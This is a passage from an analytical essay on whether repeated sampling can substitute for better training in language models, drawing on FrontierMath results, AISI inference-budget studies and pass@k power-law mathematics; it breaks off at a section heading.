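For Tiers 1 to 3, f is about 0.43, so measured coverage could never exceed 57%, even for a perfect model with unlimited attempts. Epoch AI's pooled runs had already reached 57%. On these assumptions, the models of October 2025 had together solved nearly every sound problem, and GPT-5 alone had solved about 80% of them in 32 attempts. GPT-5's gains would then have been shrinking partly because few sound problems were left, so the flattening of its curve would not be evidence of a ceiling below 100% of the sound problems.

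The assumptions are probably too simple. A model may sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem, for instance by working out what the author meant. The agreement at 57% could therefore be partly a coincidence.

But GPT-5's score on the corrected problems suggests that the errors mattered a lot. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists a score of 55% on Tiers 1 to 3, while the formula predicts about 51% from GPT-5's earlier score of 29%. With the errors corrected, GPT-5 scored higher in an ordinary evaluation than Epoch AI had expected it to score with any number of attempts. The October study is therefore poor evidence that half of these problems were beyond GPT-5, or that 20% were beyond every model of the time.

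### Scores on the corrected tiers

Later models score far higher. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports Tier 4 scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% (40 of the 41 private problems) for GPT-6 Astra. The highest Tier 4 score Epoch AI lists is 100%, compared with 22% for GPT-5.

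On Tiers 1 to 3, these scores do not show that newer models can solve problems the older ones could not. In October 2025, 125 private problems remained unsolved. The June correction affected 128 problems, including any among the ten public ones. The two groups may largely overlap, in which case the older models had few sound problems left to solve.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for Tier 4. By October 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 private problems, which left 39. Epoch AI fixed two problems in January and corrected or removed another 19 in June, so at most 21 of the 39 were faulty and at least 18 were sound. GPT-6 Astra failed on only one problem in the corrected set, so it must have solved at least 17 of these 18. Claude Fable 5 failed on five, so it must have solved at least 13.

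There is little sign that access to the answers explains the progress, although OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 original benchmark problems. Anthropic had no such access, and its model also did well. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved ten of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see but only five of the other 28.

Tier 4 is therefore the best evidence in FrontierMath that newer models solve problems their predecessors did not. But the older models made far fewer attempts at it. GPT-5 Pro's total of eight came from two runs, whereas the ceiling on Tiers 1 to 3 came from 127 runs by many models. GPT-5 Pro might have solved some of the 18 problems after a hundred attempts. Someone would have to run the 2025 models many times on the corrected Tier 4 to distinguish between the two views.

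### Beyond 32 attempts

Even on a benchmark without errors, a curve that flattens by the 32nd attempt would not show what happens with much larger budgets. Advocates of sampling can point out that Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. If GPT-5 had kept gaining 1.5 points with every doubling, a million attempts per problem, or about 15 more doublings, would have raised its coverage on the old Tiers 1 to 3 from 46% to about 69%. The study's trend implies this would not happen, but that prediction extrapolates from five measured doublings to another 15.

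Epoch AI gives an example of a problem that 32 attempts can miss. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. An attempt then succeeds once in 1,024 times, and the model needs 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem. All 32 attempts would fail about 97% of the time. Epoch AI would still describe such a problem as within reach, so its definition includes problems that need far more attempts than the experiment used.

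A different scaffold could also raise the plateau. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had announced two sets of scores for o3 and o3-mini, one at or below 10% and the other at or above 25%. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini scored 11%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more inference or a different subset of the problems. If the better scaffold and extra inference explain much of the gap, a plateau measured with one scaffold may underestimate what the same model can do with another.

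Supporters of training reply that a buyer who can afford 32 attempts at each problem gains little from moving to 64, whatever would happen after a million. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solves 22% of the corrected Tier 4, while Claude Fable 5 solved 88% ten months later. For most buyers, waiting ten months would have been cheaper than paying for thousands of attempts by GPT-5. But newer models may also use more inference on each question, so a fair test of training must give both models the same inference budget.

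They can also argue that repeated attempts do not build on one another, so the thousandth is no more likely to succeed than the first. Letting the model learn from its failures might help, but the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that AI systems struggle to do this. Results from a board game are only indirect evidence about mathematics, where a failed proof can still contain a useful lemma for the next attempt.

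## The view that training raises what extra inference can buy

According to the third view, training makes extra inference more useful. If that is right, newer models' lead over older ones should grow with the sample budget, and the amount of extra inference needed to make up for less training will vary from problem to problem.

With S(T, I) again standing for performance, take two levels of training computation, T₁ < T₂, and two levels of inference computation per problem, I₁ < I₂. The view predicts that

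S(T₂, I₂) − S(T₂, I₁) > S(T₁, I₂) − S(T₁, I₁).

On this view, a better-trained model gains more from the same increase in inference. This can't hold everywhere, because a model that already solves nearly every problem on a small inference budget has little left to gain.

### Why long problems may favour training

Suppose one wrong step ruins an attempt, and a weaker model gets each step right 95% of the time and a stronger one 99%.

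| Steps in the solution | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model's attempts needed to match one by the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 7.9 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 13% | 3,800 |

Matching the same improvement in training takes 1.5 times as much inference on the short problem and 3,800 times as much on the long one. More samples can still replace training in principle, but the number needed rises so steeply with the length of the solution that hardly anyone would run that many. The token limit on each attempt also matters. If it allows only 50 steps, neither model can solve the 200-step problem, and raising it helps the stronger model far more.

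Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of reasoning models of several sizes. The models were tested on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. For a model of a given size, the chance of a correct solution fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew. It fell more slowly for larger models, although this advantage grew less than proportionally with model size. The larger models did not become more efficient, since their answers lengthened with problem size in much the same way as the smaller models' answers. The difficulty of real research problems can't be adjusted this way, and a model working on one can also notice and repair a wrong step, which my table assumes it can't do.

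### Three generations on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested this view on frontier systems in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

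Each model made five separate attempts at every task in each of two conditions. After every submission, it received feedback on whether its answer was correct in one condition, and only confirmation that the answer was saved in the other. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

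| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
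| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench gained almost nothing from a budget 625 times larger, so this kind of extra inference does little for some tasks.

FrontierMath is the closest of the five to open problems in mathematics, but its result is the least certain. The test used only 12 problems, so each counts for 8.3 points. The average gain is about one and a half problems, and the margin of error is nearly as large. The 12 come from the public part of the benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that these problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

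They counted a curve as having levelled off if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets, as the third view predicts. This pattern was weaker without feedback, though, and very few successes separate a rising curve from a flat one. Each condition has 60 attempts, five on each of twelve problems. If just one attempt first succeeds between 5 and 10 million tokens, the curve rises by 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase, and counts as still rising.

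McFadyen and colleagues also used data that AISI had already collected on cybersecurity. Ten models had attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps, so a plateau has to be interpreted alongside the number of steps completed.

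The most direct test of the third view compares how much different models gain from extra tokens. For each model, McFadyen and colleagues measured a slope, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where the model began to solve tasks to the point where its performance levelled off. They ranked the models by slope and by release date. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

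| Benchmark | Correlation between release date and slope |
|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.07 |
| HealthBench Hard | −0.07 |

Six models in random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.60 about 7% of the time. The evidence for the view is therefore strong in cybersecurity, suggestive in mathematics and command-line work, and almost absent elsewhere.

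### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the old ones more often, or because it needs fewer tokens to do so. McFadyen and colleagues separated these with regressions. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts succeeded. For each benchmark, they then fitted

chance of reaching a task = α + β₁g + β₂π + β₃gπ,

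where g is the model's release date, rescaled so that the newest model is one unit above the oldest, and π is the median success rate of the other models on that task. A high π means an easy task. Both variables are centred on their averages, so β₁ is the estimated difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty. They fitted similar equations for reliability, the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within reach, and for the logarithm of the number of output tokens needed.

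| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency (log₁₀ of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | +0.605 | −0.165 (not significant) |
| Capture the flag | +0.488 | +0.218 | −0.599 (75% fewer tokens) |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | +0.146 | −0.174 (33% fewer) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.223 | +0.030 (not significant) |
| HealthBench Hard | +0.097 | +0.009 (not significant) | −0.294 (49% fewer) |
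| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | +0.102 | −0.092 (19% fewer) |

On FrontierMath, the newest model's chance of reaching an average problem is about 63 percentage points higher than the oldest model's, with no clear reduction in token use. Reach also improved significantly more on the harder tasks in FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag set. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress between generations came mainly from reach and reliability. If newer models had only needed less computation for the same work, as in the simplest form of the sampling view, token use should have fallen further and more consistently.

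But a gain in reach may only mean that a rare success has become common, as with tiers that researchers define by order of solution. If an older model succeeds on 5% of attempts and a newer one on 30%, the older model has a 9% chance of getting the two successes it needs in ten attempts, and the newer one has an 85% chance. The difficulty scale has the same weakness because it also comes from the models' own results.

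### Longer attempts and more attempts

On an open problem, a proof checker can show whether a model's attempt worked, much as the feedback condition did. On FrontierMath, feedback made no significant difference. The success rate rose from the first submission to the last by 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 points without it, and 90% of the gain came within three submissions. With feedback, 30% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 5% used up their tokens. Many of the flat stretches in these curves therefore occur because the model had run out of new ideas or because the repetition rule stopped it before it found one.

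Feedback helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Many of those submissions were short answers, and a model told its answer was wrong kept trying others.

McFadyen and colleagues also used the same attempts to compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the split. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

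This narrows the third view, because in these generations better training went with larger gains from long attempts but smaller gains from separate ones. The gains from separate attempts shrank partly because a model that already solves most of the problems leaves few for further attempts to solve. Still, running a thousand short attempts may be a poor way to use the newest model.

### Beyond the budgets used in training

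To explain why an older model would stop benefiting from a longer attempt, Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests looking at how much computation the model used per task in training. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task during reinforcement learning may improve with length up to 100,000 tokens and then stop. If it is still improving at a million tokens, Tillman calls this compute extrapolation.

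A single enormous training task would distort this comparison, so Tillman chooses a baseline, N, such that tasks using at most N FLOP each account for 99% of the total training computation. Suppose a lab trains a model on a million tasks at 10^17 FLOP each and one task at 10^21 FLOP. The large task makes up just under 1% of the total, so N is still 10^17. If the model keeps improving until it has spent 10^20 FLOP on a new problem, it extrapolates by a factor of 1,000.

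Tillman calls that factor the ceiling. The slope measures how well the extra computation works on the way there. Let f be a curve fitted to the model's scores at budgets up to N, and let C be a larger budget. The slope is the number p for which

measured score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

If f gives 40% at N and predicts 60% at 100 × N, but the model scores 55%, then p = 15/20 = 0.75, meaning the extra computation produced three quarters of the predicted gain. Tillman expects the slope to fall when computation far exceeds N, but thinks that many methods will have an extremely high ceiling or none at all.

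Open problems probably need more work than almost any task in a training run, so a model without compute extrapolation would waste most of a large inference budget on them. Tillman believes that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked compute extrapolation, and that laboratories did not begin to overcome this until the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) describes behaviour that fits this account. As puzzles became more complex, early reasoning models at first wrote more. Past a certain complexity they wrote less and their accuracy collapsed, even though they had tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped them. In cybersecurity, AISI found that many older models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress and recovered badly from failures. Since November 2025, recent models have made good use of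 budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and have solved some tasks that no model had solved before.

This evidence is indirect, because laboratories seldom disclose the budgets they use in training, which may differ greatly from those evaluators usually use. A model that benefits from 50 million tokens may be extrapolating from training on much shorter tasks, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that length. In the second case, the larger inference budget became useful only because the training budget had grown first.

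The method of training may matter as much as the length of the tasks. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared models that learn by copying expert solutions with models that learn from scores on their own attempts. They proved that, under their assumptions, the advantage of learning from scores grows with the square root of the inference budget as the training data also grow. A fourfold increase in the budget would then double the advantage.

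### Curves in place of single scores

If training changes the shape of a model's curve, a score at one budget is a poor measure of progress. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown argues that "single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends". He proposes that evaluators plot performance against computation, and that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic use at high budgets.

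METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, thinks new models probably reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. If new models only reached the same scores at lower cost, METR points out, the cost of reaching one fixed score would be enough to measure the improvement. METR bases its view on McFadyen and colleagues and on another AISI study, so it is not independent support.

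The inference budget used in testing affects how fast AI appears to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In cybersecurity, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This is good evidence for the third view, because if extra inference had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the growth rate would have been the same at both budgets. However, long horizons are hard to measure. In another post, quoted by METR, AISI reports that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap are too high to calculate horizons.

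METR also distinguishes two ways to draw such a curve. An evaluator can run the model separately at each budget, or run it once with a large budget and record its progress at each point. McFadyen and colleagues used the second method, so their score at one million tokens comes from runs that were allowed ten million. A model told it had only one million tokens might work faster and score higher at that point, which would make the gain from the larger budget smaller.

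Newer models may also use more inference compute simply because they take on tasks that would take a person longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on inference relative to the cost of human work on the same task. Only the latter means that developers are relying more heavily on inference to get their results. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to human working time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. If mathematics followed the same pattern, which AISI has not tested, we would learn little from a model's failure after ten million tokens on a problem that needs months of expert work.

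### What changes between one model and the next

These comparisons show what changed between releases, but they can't isolate which part of the change was responsible. GPT-5.4 may differ from GPT-5 in its data, algorithms, size and training computation, and a regression on release date attributes their combined effect to "generation". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that computation for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. It also finds that different training methods approach different performance ceilings as computation grows, so two laboratories could use the same amount of computation and produce models of different ability.

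A developer might also train a new model in skills that help with long attempts in particular, such as summarising its earlier work or using a command line. These skills would suit it to the program that McFadyen and colleagues used. AISI also found that the newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

This matters to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a larger training run, and to anyone who wants to predict progress from computation alone. It matters little to a buyer choosing between more attempts now and a better model later, since the buyer gets all the improvements at once.

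### Checkpoints from a single run

A controlled experiment would compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at successive stages of one training run. These share the same architecture, data and method, and differ only in the amount of training. Each checkpoint would attempt problems whose difficulty experts had judged beforehand, using the same tools and the same wide range of inference budgets.

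| View | What curves from successive checkpoints should look like |
|---|---|
| More samples can replace training | The same shape, shifted towards lower budgets |
| Training decides which problems a model can solve | Each curve flattens at a similar, fairly small budget, but later ones flatten at a higher score |
| Training makes extra inference more useful | Later checkpoints keep improving at budgets where earlier ones have flattened |

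No laboratory appears to have published this experiment for a frontier model. Jones's study of the board game Hex comes close. It found a nearly constant exchange rate between training and inference compute, which favours the sampling view, at least until play is almost perfect. However, a Hex search program has exact rules and does not have to keep a long argument coherent.

For language models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took checkpoints at 8 to 11 levels of pretraining from models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. Each checkpoint received the same short stage of training on examples, followed by 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning kept raising the success rate with one attempt. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total computation to use for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to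 32% as the total increased. With 16 attempts the results were mixed, and in part of the range further pretraining helped more than using the same computation for reinforcement learning. The value of extra attempts may therefore depend on the kind of training a developer adds, though these models are tiny and 16 attempts is very few.

Roberts and colleagues found that the best training choice changes with the number of attempts, and the result held under two ways of estimating the effect. This shows that training and inference budgets interact in a controlled setting. But much of that interaction arises because a small model uses less compute per attempt, and the finding does not show that better training keeps a model improving through a very long attempt. Testing that would require long attempts by successive checkpoints of a large model, which only a few laboratories have.

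## Whether an unsolved problem is impossible for a model or only rarely solved

When a curve stops rising, supporters of sampling expect most of the unsolved problems to have a small but positive success chance p, while supporters of training expect p to be zero or too small to matter. Part of this disagreement is mathematical, because the shape of the curve depends on how many problems have very small values of p.

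### One problem and the average of many

If each attempt at a single problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pk), so it falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The chance that every attempt fails falls much more slowly when it is averaged over a benchmark. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this using Brown and colleagues' data from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell roughly as a power of k, k^(−b), with b between 0.19 and 0.37 depending on the model.

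The two results are compatible because problems differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and almost none of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Suppose that half of the problems with p below 0.001 also have p below 0.0001, that half of those have p below 0.00001, and so on. The model then solves about half of the remaining problems with each tenfold increase in attempts beyond 1,000.

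To derive the general rule, let f(p) be the density of problems at each value of p, and suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero. For large k,

unsolved share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C ∫₀^∞ e^(−pk) p^(b−1) dp.

Extending the integral to infinity changes almost nothing, because e^(−pk) is tiny unless p is small. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) completes the derivation by substituting z = pk, which gives

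unsolved share ≈ C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last integral, Γ(b), does not depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average falls as k^(−b), the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is 2 times as many when b = 1, 4 times when b = 0.5 and about 10 times when b = 0.3. With b = 0.3, going from 20% unsolved to 2.5% takes three halvings, or about a thousand times as many attempts.

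Putting the average p into the formula for a single problem therefore makes the forecast much too optimistic. If Pythia-160M had its average success chance of 0.27% on every MATH problem, 10,000 attempts per problem would solve practically all of them, rather than the actual 57%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this shortcut overestimates coverage whenever problems differ in p.

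Open problems may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern is common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. They also describe an exception, from a study of attempts to make models break their safety rules. Every prompt worked on one Llama model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts that succeeded only very rarely, and failures fell faster than any power law.

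### A share of impossible problems

Now suppose that p is exactly zero for a share π₀ of the problems. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage then approaches 1 − π₀ as the number of attempts grows. If the other problems follow a power law,

unsolved share ≈ π₀ + A k^(−b).

The next table compares two sets of problems. Every problem in the first set has some chance of being solved, while 5% of those in the second are impossible. I chose A and b for the second set so that the two curves agree at 10 and 100 attempts.

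| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if none are impossible (b = 0.3) | Unsolved if 5% are impossible (b = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 100 | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 5.8% |

At 1,000 attempts, the difference is one or two problems in a set of 100, which could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need far more attempts or problems to tell the two sets apart.

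A pure power law predicts that each doubling of attempts solves the same fraction of the remaining problems (about 19% when b = 0.3), and this prediction is easier to test. In GPT-5's runs on FrontierMath, the fraction kept shrinking, as it would if some problems were impossible for the model, but the benchmark's faulty problems could explain that.

There is little sign that easier mathematics problems are impossible for models. Bay and Yearick list two Llama models as reaching 98% coverage on MATH and 100% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, after 10,000 attempts. At most about 2% of the MATH problems could therefore have been impossible for either model.

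### What a run of failures rules out

For a single problem, an evaluator can work out which values of p are hard to reconcile with the failures. If a model fails n times, the largest p that a 95% confidence bound still allows is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Failed attempts | Largest p not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
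| 6 | 39% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Thirty-two failures are consistent with a model that solves the problem once in every 12 attempts. A single failure, which is all most models have recorded on most of the Erdős conjectures, rules out only success rates close to 100%.

The bound assumes that the evaluator chose the problem before seeing any results. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and p is 9% for each. After 32 attempts per problem, about five will remain unsolved by chance. Someone who studies only those five will find 32 failures on each and may wrongly conclude that they are harder than the rest.

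It also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Bay and Yearick tested this with records of a small Llama model that attempted 500 MATH problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than would be expected by chance. For independent attempts with fixed settings, p therefore seems to be a stable property of the model and the problem.

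The bound never reaches zero, however many times a model fails. To estimate how likely a problem is to be impossible, one also has to assume how common impossible problems are. In the example where 5% of problems are impossible, they make up 20% of the unsolved problems after 100 attempts, 36% after 1,000 and 86% after a million. If the power law holds for the other problems, failure is evidence of impossibility, but that evidence builds up slowly.

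Failures in short attempts are even weaker evidence of what a longer attempt could do. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested this on 57 olympiad problems. They measured how often each model produced a valid proof within 200,000 tokens, then forecast its results in single attempts up to eight times as long, as if each further 200,000 tokens were a new attempt. The forecasts were typically off by about 2 solutions for GPT-5.5, 4 for GPT-5.4 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, out of 171 long attempts per model.

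Hasan and colleagues explain the larger error by separating finding a strategy from turning it into a proof. When they gave both models a correct sketch of at most 25 words, GPT-5.5 nearly always finished the proof within the first 200,000 tokens, whereas Opus 4.8 still benefited from more. Including this measurement in the forecast cut the error for Opus 4.8 from about 7 to 3. A model can therefore find the right idea and still fail a short attempt, so a low success rate in short attempts may poorly predict its success in long ones.

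### Can p be exactly zero?

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. If the program samples from the full vocabulary, every possible text has some probability, including every correct proof that fits within the length limit. In this sense p is above zero for any problem with a short enough solution.

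In practice, the chance p that an attempt succeeds can be exactly zero. Many users sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability, and p is zero if every correct solution needs a token outside that group at some point. It is also zero if the shortest solution exceeds the token limit, if the reference answer is wrong, or if the task is to prove a false statement. More training would not help in the last two cases either.

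A model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, p, can be above zero and still be too small to be useful. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct decisions and the model makes each one correctly half the time. Then p is 0.5^100, or about 10^(−30). If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters, 10^30 attempts would use about 10^45 FLOP, as much as a hundred billion billion training runs at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No one could buy that much compute, so the problem is impossible in practice. If further training raised the chance of each correct decision to 90%, p would be about one in 38,000, and a well-funded laboratory might be able to afford enough attempts for an important problem.

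Scientific hypotheses that combine several innovations may also be hard to find by repeated sampling, because a single attempt has to get every innovation right. *MOOSE-Star* (2026), a study of training models to generate scientific hypotheses, gives this explanation for its finding that brute-force sampling levelled off and left many cases practically unsolved at feasible budgets. It proposes having the model generate one innovation at a time.

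The disagreement over sampling is therefore more about how many problems have a p between, say, one in a million and one in a hundred than about whether p is zero. A model can solve those problems with a large sample budget but will usually miss them with a small one. If p is far below that range for most unsolved problems, only a better model or method will help.

### Forecasts from small samples

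If the distribution of p determines the curve, researchers should be able to estimate that distribution from a few attempts and predict what many more would achieve. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a flexible distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculated pass@k from it. For problems the model never solved in n attempts, nobody can tell a p of 0.1/n from a p of 0.001/n. To handle these problems, they chose the distribution so that the predicted share of problems with p below 1/n matched the observed share with no successes.

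They compared this with the usual method, which draws a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error in their estimate of b was about ten times smaller. On the real data they showed only that the two methods gave similar exponents when both used all the attempts.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found faults in both methods. The points on the straight-line chart all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at large k, in which case a line fitted to small k has the wrong slope. Some of these lines predicted pass rates above 100%. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues put too much weight on very small values of p, so it underestimated pass rates at large k.

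Kazdan and colleagues assume instead that p follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, and choose the parameters that make the observed successes and failures most likely. They also make more attempts at the harder problems, always choosing next the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties by fewest attempts. This helps because results on easy problems provide almost no information about the far end of the curve.

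The method was tested on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. It forecast the results at much larger budgets from a small part of these records. Its forecasts were closer to the real results than those of the earlier methods across the models and datasets, which is better evidence than a test on artificial data.

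The method is less useful for deciding whether a problem is impossible, because it assumes that every p is strictly between 0 and 1. A beta distribution doesn't allow for a group of problems with p = 0, so the forecast always approaches 100% with enough attempts, whatever the data. Impossible problems would also distort the choice of what to attempt next. Once the model had solved every other problem at least once, the rule would spend the rest of the budget on the impossible ones, because they never gain a success.

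Kazdan and colleagues also note that, with 10,000 attempts per problem, they could not measure a success rate p below about 0.0001, and that frontier laboratories may need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger. Their method does not apply to attempts that learn from earlier ones. If a large set of problems resembles the sample, the method could estimate how many of them a bigger budget would solve, but not which unsolved problem will be solved next.

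### Unsolved after six attempts

Developers often need to decide which problems are too hard for a model, for example when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning. Many label a problem too hard if a few attempts all fail. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this label on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model made six attempts at each of 1,000 questions from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH and 1,000 from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Between 5% and 44% of the questions remained unsolved, depending on the model and the benchmark.

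The models then tried the unsolved questions six more times using greedy decoding, which chooses the likeliest token at every step. In five of these runs, Zhou and colleagues also changed the model's internal state before it wrote its answer. At one layer of the network, they replaced the numbers that represented the last token of the question with zeros, random numbers or a shuffled copy of the originals.

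Between them, these six runs solved 10% to 29% of the questions that had seemed too hard. Greedy decoding alone solved at most 9%. In one example, the model had to count the ways to arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table with the two green ones apart. All six ordinary attempts gave wrong answers, but greedy decoding and one of the altered runs found the correct answer, 588. Zhou and colleagues conclude that six failures do not distinguish questions that are hard for the model from questions that random sampling happened to miss.

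The conclusion is sound, but the interventions may have contributed little to it. Six failures exclude only a p above 39%, so further ordinary attempts should solve many of the same questions. Zhou and colleagues did make three more ordinary attempts per question, and their counts allow a comparison with greedy decoding plus two interventions:

| Model on MMLU-Pro | Unsolved after six attempts | Solved by three more ordinary attempts | Solved by greedy decoding and two interventions |
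|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 322 | 45 (14%) | 55 (17%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 336 | 70 (21%) | 66 (20%) |

For these two models, the interventions did about as well as more sampling. MMLU-Pro also offers up to ten answers per question, so six random guesses would include the right one almost half the time. Guessing is less likely to explain the results on GSM8K and MATH, where the six runs solved 10% to 23% of the unsolved questions.

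Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the unmodified model would solve these questions in ordinary use. Even after two more interventions, 66% to 88% of the unsolved questions remained unsolved. The experiment is good evidence against calling a problem impossible after a handful of failures, but it provides little evidence about problems that remain unsolved after thousands of attempts.

### How training changes the hard tail

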